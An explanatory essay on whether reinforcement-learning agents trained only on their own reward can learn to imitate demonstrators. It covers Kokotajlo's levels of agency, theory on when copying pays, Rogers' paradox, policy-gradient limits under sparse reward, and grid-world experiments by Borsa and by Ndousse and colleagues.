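# Can agents trained by reinforcement learning learn to learn by imitation?

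## The question and the ladder of agency it comes from

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by reward. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Humans learn in much the same way, but they also learn by watching someone who already knows how to do something and copying them. The question is whether an agent trained only on its own rewards can come to do this too, even though nobody trained it to copy. If it can, it could pick up new tasks much faster than its training method would suggest, and a developer who knew only that method would struggle to predict what the agent might learn from those around it.

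### How reinforcement learning works

For example, an agent might have to find food in a simulated maze with a fork near the entrance. The left branch ends in a wall and the right branch leads to the food. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the squares immediately around it) and chooses an action, which is a move in one of four directions. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for every other step. An episode is one run through the maze, which starts at the entrance and ends when the agent reaches the food or has made fifty moves. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

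At the start the weights are random and so are the moves. In most episodes the agent wanders until time runs out. Now and then it blunders into the food, and the training algorithm then changes the weights slightly, so that the moves of that episode become more likely. After enough episodes the agent turns right at the fork every time. The quantity that the algorithm pushes up is usually the expected discounted return:

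E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, food on the eleventh move is worth about 0.60 and food on the twenty-first about 0.36, so the agent also learns to prefer short routes.

Every term in that sum is a reward to the agent itself, but other agents may well appear in its observations, so it could learn to copy them. A reward fixes the end and leaves the means open, which is much of the attraction of agents in general. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, points out that a user often cannot specify in advance all the plans and sub-goals that a problem will require, and that an AI agent lets the user set a goal and some constraints while the system develops the means. Copying a neighbour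 could be one such means.

The ability to learn by imitation would be valuable wherever trial and error is slow. *Three seasons of RL*, an essay on the roles reinforcement learning (RL) has played, describes RL as a tool for making systems act strategically, which may involve many actions in sequence or reward over a very long horizon. Suppose the maze has ten two-way forks in a row, no way back, and food only at the end of the one correct path. Researchers call this a sparse reward. An agent that chooses at random will find the food about once in 1,024 attempts, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. An agent that could watch another walk the path and remember the turns would need to see it only once.

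### Six levels

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, supplied the framework for this question. *Agency* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a sequence of six posts on the forum LessWrong, sets out his view of what agents are and why they matter. The fifth post, *Gradations of Agency* (2022), ranks families of algorithms by how they choose actions. Each level takes more computation than the one below it and, if done right, is more powerful and more general.

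| Level | What the system does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What worked for its ancestors | Senses, and built-in responses to them |
| 2 | What worked for itself | Memory and a channel for reward |
| 3 | What worked for similar others in similar situations | A judgement of similarity, and memory of what others did and how it turned out |
| 4 | What worked when it imagined various plans | A model of the world that predicts the results of hypothetical actions |
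| 5 | Thinks in ways that worked for itself | Adjustable settings for thinking, such as how many options to consider |
| 6 | Thinks in ways that worked for others, or that it predicts will work better | Imitation and planning, applied to thinking itself |

Kokotajlo illustrates the lower levels with a simple creature. At Level 1 it runs from red things and towards green things because it was born that way. At Level 2 it starts out reacting at random, runs into some red things, receives negative reward, and learns to avoid them. This is RL as described above. To extend his illustration, a Level 3 creature could learn to avoid red things without touching any, by seeing a creature like itself touch one and come to harm.

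To take that step, the observer has to recognise that the other creature is relevantly like itself, and later that its own situation resembles the one it saw. It also has to turn a movement seen from the outside into a movement of its own. The hardest part for an RL agent may be judging success. When another agent reaches the food, only that agent receives the reward, so the observer has to infer from what it sees, perhaps from the food vanishing, that something good has happened.

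Kokotajlo got the idea of such a ranking from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He does not say which work he means, but the ranking closely resembles a scheme Dennett published in the 1990s. Dennett's Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things out and repeat what brings reward. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test an action in an inner model of the world, so a bad idea can fail there without harming them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, adopt tools for thinking from their culture, especially words.

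Levels 1, 2 and 4 match the Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures, and Level 6 has much in common with the Gregorian ones. Level 3 has no corresponding creature. Dennett's scheme puts learning from others at the top, with language and culture, whereas Kokotajlo puts copying simple actions below planning (whether animals acquired the abilities in that order is a separate matter). Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also goes from reward to planning with no imitation stage in between. He argues that artificial RL systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that can reasonably be described as acting for reasons. Most RL systems do not search ahead. Model-free RL, the simpler kind, learns directly which actions lead to reward, without learning to predict what the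 environment will do next.

Readers of Kokotajlo's post tried to place real systems on the ladder. One put most humans at Levels 4 to 5, AlphaZero (a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself) at Level 5, and GPT-3 (a language model OpenAI released in 2020) at Level 4 if prompted well. Kokotajlo replied that he would have put humans at Level 6, though they mostly think at lower levels. These were quick opinions, not based on measurements. AlphaZero also does not fit the ladder neatly. Kokotajlo says that Level 4 includes Level 3 thinking as a special case, yet AlphaZero learned without any human games to copy. A system can apparently plan very well without ever having learned by watching someone else, so a high place on the ladder is not evidence of imitation.

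The same reader objected that Level 6 merges two abilities of very different difficulty. The reader argued that people often adopt ways of thinking from others, at school for instance, but far fewer improve their ways of thinking by working through imagined cases. Kokotajlo had given his own history as an example of both. He first imitated others by reading about expected utility, the rule of weighing each outcome by its probability, and starting to use it. Later he read about cases in which the rule seems to go wrong, thought through how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and modified his use of it. Kokotajlo agreed with the reader that the level should be split in two. The ladder therefore includes two kinds of imitation, copying actions and copying methods of thought. The question about RL agents is primarily about copying actions, since a system that cannot do that is unlikely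 to copy a method of thought.

### The claim about climbing

In *Why agents are powerful*, which closed the sequence, Kokotajlo (2022) argues that developers will get systems from higher and higher levels of the ladder, and eventually agents, if they select for systems that learn faster and score higher in a larger and more diverse range of environments. He originally used "agent" to mean a learner and a planner joined in a loop. The planner chooses actions that bring in more useful data and more resources, and both improve the next round of planning.

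By that definition, agency starts at Level 4. But Kokotajlo allows that a Level 3 system, which has no planner, would behave remarkably like such a loop in many settings, because it would imitate others who succeed. It would tend to do worse without good examples to imitate.

He expects the climb because knowledge, money and power help with a very broad range of goals and accumulate faster around higher-level algorithms. He compares this to transport, where a machine that moves itself does better than a series of conveyor belts for most jobs of moving something from one place to another. Belts could have been cheaper everywhere, but in our world they plainly aren't. He considers the claim about agents empirical in the same way.

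More precisely, Kokotajlo claims that beyond a certain size, the most powerful and general algorithm for a given complexity and amount of computation is an agent. Developers could still get other kinds of powerful systems, but only by doing something clever and costly, such as selecting against agency. He means the argument to cover mesa-optimisers too, which are trained networks that pursue their own objectives through internal search. He expects them to arise even from data and rewards that nobody designed to produce them.

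The argument does not show that an agent will learn to imitate. It concerns the best algorithm possible within a given budget, but training changes the weights in many small steps and may never find that algorithm, so a network large enough to imitate might still not learn to. The argument also refers to a diverse range of environments, but an agent that always trains alone has nobody to imitate, however long it trains and however varied the mazes are. More training can therefore lead to Level 3 only if it includes others worth copying. The argument also does not require a system to pass through Level 3 on its way to Level 4.

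Kokotajlo called the theory "a beta version at best" and said that he had offered many analogies and intuitions but "nothing like a proof or decisive empirical study". By then he had stopped giving the sequence priority because, as he explained in a note to readers, other people were writing good work on similar lines. Researchers with other purposes ran most of the experiments that bear on the step from Level 2 to Level 3, and the results are mixed.

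### The training algorithm and the trained policy

The ladder ranks algorithms, and an RL system contains two, which may be on different levels. One is the training algorithm, which changes the weights in response to reward. The other is whatever procedure the trained network uses to turn observations into actions.

We cannot tell from the word "agent" which level of agency a trained policy has reached. According to *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a LessWrong essay, researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, before the deep learning era, for reasons unrelated to whether the policies would think as agents do. The essay grants that RL works well on tasks that seem to call for autonomous action, such as video games and robotics, but counts this as only weak evidence that RL produces agents in the fuller sense.

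A change to the maze shows how the two algorithms can be at different levels. Suppose that the food now moves to the end of a different path at the start of every episode, and that a second agent, the demonstrator, always knows where it is. Remembering the route from earlier episodes no longer helps, but watching where the demonstrator goes and then going there works in every episode. If the learner stumbles on this habit, the training algorithm will strengthen it like any other behaviour that precedes reward. The training algorithm remains at Level 2, since it only responds to the learner's own reward, but the policy it produces is at Level 3, because it does what worked for someone else.

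A process on one level can produce a learner on the next, as happened in evolution. Natural selection, a Level 1 process, preserved what worked for ancestors, including brains that learn from reward. This example doesn't show how often that happens or what it requires.

The same example involves two kinds of learning, on different time scales. Learning in the weights is the lasting change that training makes to the network's parameters, usually over a very large number of episodes. Learning within an episode leaves the parameters unchanged. The network keeps what it has seen in an internal memory, or in a stored record of recent observations, and acts differently as a result. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train a policy by RL on many varied tasks so that the policy itself learns each new task within the episode. The learned imitation discussed here would normally be an instance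 of this, because training builds the ability to copy into the weights and the agent then copies within an episode.

Keeping the time scales apart also guards against mistaking a demonstrator's help during training for a policy that itself learns from others. Suppose an agent happens to follow a demonstrator to food, receives the reward and, over many repetitions, learns the route. The demonstrator made the agent more likely to find the food, but the agent learned from its own reward, as at Level 2. This still counts as social learning, a broad term for any change in behaviour that comes from observing other agents or the effects of their actions. To show that the policy itself learns from others, an experimenter has to hold the weights fixed and test whether the agent's behaviour still changes after it has watched another agent.

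### Imitation learning and learned imitation

Much of the literature on machines that imitate is about imitation learning, a different problem in which the developer collects demonstrations and trains the policy to match them. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the sum of −log π(a | o) over the demonstrations, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a given the observation o. The sum falls as the policy comes to agree with the demonstrator, and no reward is involved.

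A policy trained this way on the first maze will turn right at the fork, but it may be unable to copy a new demonstrator in a new maze, because the copying took place in training. In learned imitation, the trained agent itself observes another agent and copies it, although no objective called for copying. It copies because copying leads to food, which it is rewarded for reaching, whereas a policy trained by behavioural cloning heads for food only because the demonstrator did.

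Level 3, as Kokotajlo describes it, depends on seeing what another agent did and how it fared. One reader took it to be ordinary transfer learning, in which a developer starts from weights that another network has learned, and imagined agents borrowing one another's weights when they get stuck. Such borrowing might speed up training considerably, but it involves no observation of behaviour and would work equally well between networks that never shared an environment.

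Some training methods lie between the two. A developer may give the agent a small bonus for staying near the demonstrator, which is close to rewarding imitation directly. The developer may instead add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective alongside the reward, such as predicting the next observation. When a demonstrator is in view, the agent must attend to what it will do in order to predict well, even though the objective does not reward copying it. Even a developer who uses reward alone decides whether there is a demonstrator, how competent it is, and whether the task is too hard to solve without it.

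### Five tests

Given these distinctions, we should apply five tests to a claim that an RL agent has learned to imitate. An agent may well pass some and fail others.

1. The agent's behaviour changes because it observed a demonstrator. To check this, the experimenter runs the same agent on the same task with the demonstrator absent, hidden or moving at random, and compares the scores. An agent that can solve the maze by itself will otherwise look like a good copier.

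2. No objective demanded copying. Neither the reward nor any auxiliary loss pays the agent for matching the demonstrator or keeping close to it. Where the developer added a loss for predicting observations, the agent passes with a qualification, because that loss directs attention to the demonstrator without paying for imitation.

3. The ability carries over to new tasks and new demonstrators. An agent that trained with a single partner on a few layouts may have learned no more than to pursue a shape of a certain colour. Mazes that it has never met, and demonstrators that look or move differently, will show whether it has learned anything more general.

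4. The agent copies selectively, according to success. Kokotajlo's Level 3 is about doing what worked, and this requires some way of telling good examples from bad ones. The experimenter can provide one demonstrator that finds the food and another that wanders about. An agent that follows either of them equally readily is responding to company, and will go wrong as soon as the company is incompetent.

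5. What the agent learned survives the demonstrator's departure. The experimenter removes the demonstrator partway through an episode, keeps the weights fixed, and watches whether the agent can still find its way to the food. If it has only been walking behind the demonstrator, its score will fall back to what it could manage alone.

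## Theory: when copying pays, and when training can find it

An agent can learn to copy only if copying brings it more reward than anything it could do alone, and only if the training algorithm discovers and strengthens copying. Theorists have shown that copying often brings more reward. It is much less certain that training will discover it, because an algorithm that responds only to reward learns nothing from a demonstration that ends without reward.

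### What a visible demonstrator adds

Suppose a room has eight identical-looking doors, and food is placed behind one at random before each episode. The agent opens one door and the episode ends. If the agent is alone, no policy can find the food more than one time in eight on average. Now suppose a demonstrator who knows where the food is walks up to the right door first, and there is enough food for both. An agent that goes to the same door will eat every time.

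Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of this argument. They divide what the agent observes into a part that it can influence, such as its own position, and a part that it cannot, which includes the demonstrator. If we call these s and d, a lone agent has to choose among policies of the form π(a | s), where a is the action. An agent that can see a demonstrator chooses among policies of the form π(a | s, d). The larger set contains every policy in the smaller one, since the agent is free to ignore d. The best policy in the larger set must therefore be at least as good:

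max E[return | π(a | s, d)] ≥ max E[return | π(a | s)]

Here E is the average over all the tasks the agent might face, such as the eight possible locations of the food.

The two sides would be equal if the doors were glass, because the agent could see the food for itself and the demonstrator would add nothing. The left side is strictly larger when the demonstrator's behaviour reveals something the agent cannot see that affects the agent's reward. Borsa and colleagues express this as a function that maps observations of the demonstrator to the identity of the task. In the room with eight doors, the function is "the food is behind the door where the demonstrator is standing".

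The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator does not change the learner's rewards or the effects of the learner's actions. If there were only one portion of food and the demonstrator ate it, the learner could be better off alone. The second is that the demonstrator's policy is fixed. If the demonstrator is still learning, the meaning of its behaviour changes, and a learner's policy that made good use of that behaviour earlier may do badly later.

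The argument also does not imply that the best policy is to copy. Suppose the demonstrator picks the right door with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the seven wrong doors at random. Copying it succeeds with probability q, while choosing at random among the other doors succeeds with probability (1 − q)/7. With q at 0.6, the agent should copy. With q at 0, it should avoid the demonstrator's door, which gives it one chance in seven instead of the one in eight it would have by guessing. The demonstrator is useless only when q is exactly 1/8. The best policy is to copy it when q is higher and to avoid its door when q is lower.

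Borsa and colleagues therefore treat imitation and information seeking as separate cases. An agent that seeks information works out from the demonstrator which task it is in, then does whatever is best in that task without needing the demonstrator any further. An agent that imitates repeats the demonstrator's actions, so both must have the same actions available, and the learner must be able to tell which one the demonstrator took. A single picture of the maze shows where the demonstrator is but not how it got there, so the learner needs a memory or an input that includes several recent observations. If two successive pictures show that the demonstrator has moved one square to the left, and every action always has the same effect, the learner can infer the action. Two pictures would not be enough on a slippery floor, where trying to go left sometimes carries the agent forward.

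Copying may help even when the demonstrator starts with no more knowledge than the learner, if exploring carries a penalty. Suppose each wrong door is penalized and the demonstrator does not know where the food is. It will open 3.5 wrong doors on average before it finds the food. A learner that waits and watches will avoid all of those penalties, and so will do better than the demonstrator. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) built its main experiment around a penalty of this kind.

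### Whether reward is enough for imitation

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a much broader claim in *Reward is enough* (2021), that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* lists imitation among the six abilities for which they considered reward sufficient, alongside knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language and generalisation. They reason that an agent which can keep adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly demands.

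Even some of their critics accept this for imitation. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute that a single reward number can represent everything an intelligent agent has to weigh up, but they agree that an agent could learn to imitate from one. They think separate rewards for separate objectives might at most make learning more efficient. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind go further in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* They argue that developers would have to build in very little, because imitation can emerge from trial and error in the right environments. They apply this to imitating rituals as well as practical actions, and they do not think either requires deliberation.

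Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that an agent generally cannot decide for itself how far to rely on what it learns rather than on what its designer built in. Both imitation and trial and error take time and computing capacity, and in an environment that changes quickly, what the agent observes may go out of date before the agent can absorb it. The right balance depends on how fast the environment changes, and Glukhov argues that the designer has to set it from outside.

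He is right that the designer makes important decisions, but a designer could also train the agent in many rooms, some changing quickly and some slowly, with clues to how fast each one changes. The agent would then earn more by relying on the demonstrator to the right degree in each room, and could learn to do so from reward. An agent could therefore still learn to imitate from reward in a suitable environment, though his objection does count against the idea that reward is sufficient whatever the environment contains.

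Two conditions in the original claim seem more troublesome. First, the environment must repeatedly require imitation. An environment that contains someone worth copying may still not require it if the agent can do just as well alone. Second, the agent gains the ability only "eventually", which could mean after more training than is practical.

### When copying stops paying

If every agent waits for another to open a door, none of them finds the food. The anthropologist Alan Rogers studied this problem with a model of evolution in *Does biology constrain culture* (1988). His model assumes that copying takes less effort or risk than finding out for oneself. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on Rogers' model, gives the example of wild mushrooms. Eating the kinds your neighbour eats is safer than trying them all, provided that your neighbour has stayed healthy.

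The population contains individual learners and copiers. An individual learner always discovers the right behaviour, but the discovery uses up most of the benefit. A copier pays nothing and takes over the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, which may be out of date. Let p be the proportion of copiers, u the probability that the environment has changed since the last generation, and x the probability that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. For this to happen, the environment must have stayed the same, and the copier must have picked either an individual learner or another copier who happened to be right:

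x = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + px]

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

As p approaches 1, x falls to zero because copiers increasingly copy each other and almost no one checks whether the behaviour still works.

*Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of online teaching notes, includes code for Rogers' original graph. In the code, everyone has a basic payoff of 1, the right behaviour adds another 1, individual learning costs 0.9, and u is 0.8. An individual learner therefore always gets 1.1 and a copier gets 1 + x, which produces these payoffs:

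| Proportion of copiers | Payoff to a copier | Payoff to an individual learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Close to 100% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

While copiers are rare, they do better than individual learners, so they become more common until they make up about 56% of the population, when the two payoffs are equal. The average payoff is then 1.10, the same as if nobody copied. This result, known as Rogers' paradox, contradicts the common view that culture makes a species more successful on average.

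An RL agent that trains beside a competent demonstrator with a fixed policy is like the rare copier in the top row, so the paradox does not affect it. The paradox could affect a large group of agents that train together, since the reward for copying would fall as more of them learned to copy.

Agents can escape the paradox by being selective. Suppose everyone copies first, notices at no cost whether the behaviour works, and learns individually if it does not. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour, so a copy is right whenever the environment has not changed, which is 20% of the time. The average payoff rises to 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.28, higher than anything in the table.

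The biologist Kevin Laland (2004), in *Social learning strategies*, discussed rules that animals might use to copy selectively. Some rules concern when to copy, such as when the animal is uncertain, and others concern whom to copy, such as the majority or an individual who is doing better. Laland suggested that animals may turn to others only after instinct and their own experience have failed, but before they try anything new. He presented these rules largely as predictions from theory, which few experiments had directly tested at the time.

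An agent may not need such rules built in. *Reward is enough for social learning* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) describes a model in which learners acquire them from reward. The learner treats "most people chose this" as a feature of an option, like its taste or colour. If it orders the most popular dish and enjoys it, it learns to associate both the dish and popularity with reward. It is then more likely to follow the majority in a restaurant where it knows none of the dishes. When two rules conflict, the learner follows the one whose feature is more strongly associated with reward.

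This would let an agent pass the test of copying selectively even if its objective doesn't include copying. But the modellers chose the social features in advance. An agent that sees only the pixels of a maze has to discover that some of them depict another agent and that this agent tends to succeed. The model is also slow to correct mistakes. A learner that has learned to trust older people keeps trusting a particular older person until bad results accumulate, whereas one that can reason about other people's minds could stop as soon as it found out that the person was cheating.

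### Why a demonstration without reward teaches nothing

All of this concerns the agent's best policy. Ndousse and colleagues explain why an ordinary model-free agent may never find it. In their example, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door with it and reach a goal on the other side, and it gets no reward until then. The door closes behind each agent, so a demonstrator that goes through doesn't make the task easier for those who follow. But it does show the learner an open door, which random moves would hardly ever produce.

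Many RL algorithms change the weights, θ, in the direction of the policy gradient. For a single episode this is

∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ

where sₜ is what the agent observes at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and Rₜ is the total discounted reward it receives after that step. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and Rₜ determines how large the change will be.

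Suppose the learner watches the demonstrator open the door but runs out of time before reaching the goal itself. Every reward in its episode is 0, so every Rₜ is 0 and the sum is 0. The episode therefore leaves the weights unchanged, just as it would have if the door had never opened.

In practice the algorithms have additional terms that change the weights even in an episode without reward. Many algorithms subtract an estimate of the expected reward from Rₜ. Early in training the estimate is inaccurate, so the difference isn't zero, but after enough failures the estimate approaches zero. Another common term, the entropy bonus, encourages the agent to vary its actions. Neither term makes the demonstrator's route more likely than any other.

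Q-learning, another family of algorithms, has much the same problem. Here the network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which is the discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking it. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The values start out small and random, and for a while this gives the network some information about what leads to what. Suppose the best action in s′ has a value of 0.08 and the action that led there has a value of 0.03. With γ at 0.95, the algorithm will raise the second value towards 0.076, so the network has to represent some connection between the two situations.

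But the value of 0.08 was only noise. As the agent keeps receiving no reward, all the values fall towards zero. When the demonstrator then opens the door, the target for this new situation is 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The network can output zero without representing the door, the demonstrator or the connection between them.

Both derivations apply only to an agent that has not yet received any reward from the task. If the learner blunders through the door and reaches the goal, Rₜ is positive and the algorithm strengthens everything that the agent did on the way, including any tendency to follow the demonstrator. The problem is how long the agent must wait for this to happen. (Language models face the same problem when RL sets them a task at which every attempt fails.)

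### What prediction adds

Ndousse and colleagues propose an auxiliary loss that does not depend on reward. They add layers to the network which use the current observation and action to predict the next observation, ŝₜ₊₁. The loss is the average error of these predictions over the T steps of an episode:

L = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

When the demonstrator unexpectedly opens the door, the prediction loss is positive. The algorithm can reduce this loss only by changing the weights so that the network predicts the event better next time. To predict it better, the network has to represent where the demonstrator is and what it is about to do. The learner never receives the demonstrator's observations or actions, or any label identifying it as an agent.

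The prediction layers share their earlier layers with the policy, so training that improves the predictions can also help the agent choose actions. The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the losses, and in the experiments the prediction loss had three times the weight of the policy loss (3 to 1). The prediction loss carries information about the demonstration even in an episode without reward, when the policy loss carries none.

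Since the prediction loss does not reward copying, an agent that gains little by following the demonstrator can learn to avoid the demonstrator, and knowing what it will do next may help. For the same reason, the loss alone can't make the agent copy. A network could predict perfectly that the demonstrator will pick up the key and open the door while the agent's own policy remains random. The agent still needs rewards to connect the demonstrator's success with its own actions, but it should need fewer because it no longer has to work out what the demonstrator is at the same time.

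The network may also learn to predict mainly the scenery. The agents in these experiments saw a square of seven by seven tiles, so a demonstrator on one tile takes up about 2% of the view. The average error can be very low even if the network has learned nothing about the demonstrator. How much a prediction loss helps may therefore depend on how prominent other agents are in the learner's view.

### How a trained policy can contain a learning procedure

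An agent that finds reward often enough might still learn only a fixed set of responses. Meta-reinforcement learning, in which the task changes from one episode to the next, can instead teach it how to learn. Since the weights are the same in every task, the agent can adapt to a particular task only by using its memory of the episode so far, including its own past actions and rewards. Any change in the weights that makes this memory more useful for adapting will increase the average reward, so the algorithm will keep it.

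Suppose the food stays behind the same door for twenty attempts before it moves. An agent without memory that chooses at random will find the food 2.5 times on average. An agent that remembers which doors were empty will make 3.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right door. It can then return to that door for the rest of the episode, so it finds the food 16.5 times on average. This agent is learning by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. Training strengthened this procedure because it earned more reward, without anyone programming it.

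When an informed demonstrator is in the room, the agent can do even better by watching where the demonstrator goes, remembering the door and collecting the food all twenty times. Borsa and colleagues use the same reasoning to arrive at information seeking, and they describe their work as a new case of meta-learning through RL. An agent that remembers the door will also keep finding the food if the demonstrator leaves after the first attempt.

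However, the agent can now also learn by trial and error, so copying may give only a small advantage. With a single attempt per episode, copying multiplies the reward by eight. With twenty attempts it adds 3.5 portions of food, an increase of about a fifth, and with a thousand it adds less than half a per cent. The agent has little reason to learn to copy when it loses little reward by exploring. Consistent with this, Ndousse and colleagues found that their agents did not come to rely on demonstrators when wrong choices carried no penalty.

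What the agent learns also depends on what varies between episodes. If the food were always behind the third door, training would store that fact in the weights, and the agent would not need the demonstrator.

### An easy task and a hard one

We can estimate how quickly training would find copying in a simple case, the room with eight doors and one attempt per episode. An untrained agent chooses at random, so it will pick the demonstrator's door one time in eight, or in about 125 of 1,000 episodes. It gets a reward in those episodes and no others. The food is behind each door equally often, so preferring a particular door brings no advantage on average, and copying is the only habit that reward consistently strengthens.

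For example, suppose the policy has one adjustable weight, θ, which makes the demonstrator's door more attractive. The probability of copying is

m = e^θ / (e^θ + 7)

This is 1/8 when θ is 0. The expected reward is also m, and its gradient with respect to θ is m(1 − m), or about 0.11 at the start. If each update changes θ by a tenth of the gradient, the agent copies 90% of the time after about 240 updates. A real network would take longer because it would first have to learn to recognise the demonstrator, but it would have plenty of rewards to learn from.

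We can replace the room with a path of ten steps, each with four possible actions, only one of which is right. Any mistake ends the episode, and the food is at the end of the path. The demonstrator walks ahead and takes the right action every time. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an agent that acts at random will succeed about once in a million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded, and until it does, the policy gradient is zero.

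Copying would be even more valuable here than in the room with the doors, since it would raise the chance of success from one in a million to certainty. But if we give this agent a similar weight for copying, the average gradient at the start is about 0.000007, roughly 15,000 times smaller than in that room. A prediction loss could help the agent recognise the demonstrator, but the first reward would not come sooner unless the loss also changed how the agent acts.

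The prospects improve rapidly if the agent already has some tendency to copy:

| Chance of copying each step | Chance of completing the path |
|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

An agent that had learned to copy 90% of the time on easier tasks, and still did so on this one, would complete the path on about a third of its first attempts. A developer could therefore start with two-step paths, where a random agent succeeds one time in sixteen, and lengthen them as the agent improves. An agent trained only on the long path would probably never learn to copy, even though copying would help it most there.

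## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Three groups of researchers have placed RL agents beside competent neighbours to test whether the agents would learn from them. Borsa and colleagues found that agents learned to follow a teacher from reward alone. Ndousse and colleagues found that ordinary agents did not benefit from demonstrators, but agents with an auxiliary loss often did. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) let agents see their neighbours' payoffs, and the agents learned a series of copying rules. These worlds are simple enough that we can work out why the results differ.

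### A teacher that knows where the goal is

Borsa and colleagues built a grid with two rooms. Each episode began with a goal in one of the eight corners, chosen at random. The teacher, a scripted agent, always had the goal's location and walked there. The learner got a reward only for reaching the goal, not for staying near the teacher. A learner that can see neither the goal nor the teacher has to check the corners one by one, and on average it will find the goal at the fourth or fifth.

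The learner saw the map from above as a set of layers. One layer showed the walls and another showed the learner's own position. The researchers could add a layer for the teacher, a layer for the goal, or both, which gave four conditions:

| | No teacher | Teacher visible |
|---|---|---|
| Goal visible | Learns to go to the goal | No better, and no slower to learn |
| Goal hidden | Has to search the corners | The same at first, then much better |

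As the theory predicts, the teacher helped only when it revealed something that the learner could not see for itself.

The training algorithm was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a widely used method that trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. The researchers tried it with a feed-forward network, which reacts only to the current picture, and with an LSTM, which has a memory. The teacher helped both networks; even without a memory, a learner can walk towards the teacher's current position.

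The researchers then added a third room and a fourth, and trained the agents on each layout in turn. In the largest layout, agents with a teacher succeeded almost immediately, while agents that had neither a teacher nor a view of the goal sometimes failed to finish.

In another version, the learner saw only a room-sized area around itself, so it had to keep up with the teacher to benefit. The teacher made a difference only in layouts with two or more rooms. In the larger layouts, learners with a teacher did as well as, or slightly better than, lone agents that could see the goal whenever it was nearby.

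The trained agent looked for the teacher, moved close to it and followed it to the goal. This also worked, without further training, in a layout of nine rooms that the agent had never seen. But when the researchers took the teacher away, the agent went to a goal only if one was in view. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room and waited for the teacher to appear. It had crossed these rooms many times but hadn't learned its way around them, because following the teacher had been enough.

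To fix this, the researchers continued training the agent while hiding the teacher at random, with a probability that rose every 250,000 steps from 25% to 50%, 75% and finally 100%. The resulting agent could find goals alone, but it learned to do so through weight updates during training, not within an episode.

### Goal Cycle

The teacher in the two rooms had privileged information. Ndousse and colleagues tested whether agents would also learn from demonstrators that were merely more skilled. Their world, Goal Cycle, is a 13-by-13 grid with obstacles and three identical-looking goal tiles, all in new positions each episode. The agent has to visit the tiles repeatedly in a particular order, which it cannot see. It gets +1 for whichever tile it reaches first, then +1 for each tile it visits in the correct order and −1.5 for each tile it visits out of order.

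Three tiles allow two cycles, so a skilled agent can try one and switch to the other if it is penalized. Each learner trained beside two demonstrators that had learned to do this by RL. Like the learner, the demonstrators had to discover the order afresh in every episode. Every agent changed colour, from red towards blue as it collected rewards and back after a penalty. The colour represents prestige, which people and animals often use to decide whom to learn from.

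The researchers trained the learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. All the learners had an LSTM. Some were also trained with the prediction loss described in the theory section, and others with a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to reproduce the current observation instead of predicting the next one.

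| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the prediction loss | Every run stopped after one goal and scored at most 1 |
| With demonstrators, plain PPO | Every run stopped after one goal and scored at most 1 |
| With demonstrators and the reconstruction loss | Better |
| With demonstrators and the prediction loss | Best, with most runs beating the demonstrators |

So the agents needed both the demonstrators and an auxiliary loss. The successful learners beat their demonstrators by waiting while a demonstrator worked out the order, then following it. A demonstrator's first guess is wrong half the time, so it loses an average of 0.75 in reward finding the order, a penalty the learner avoids.

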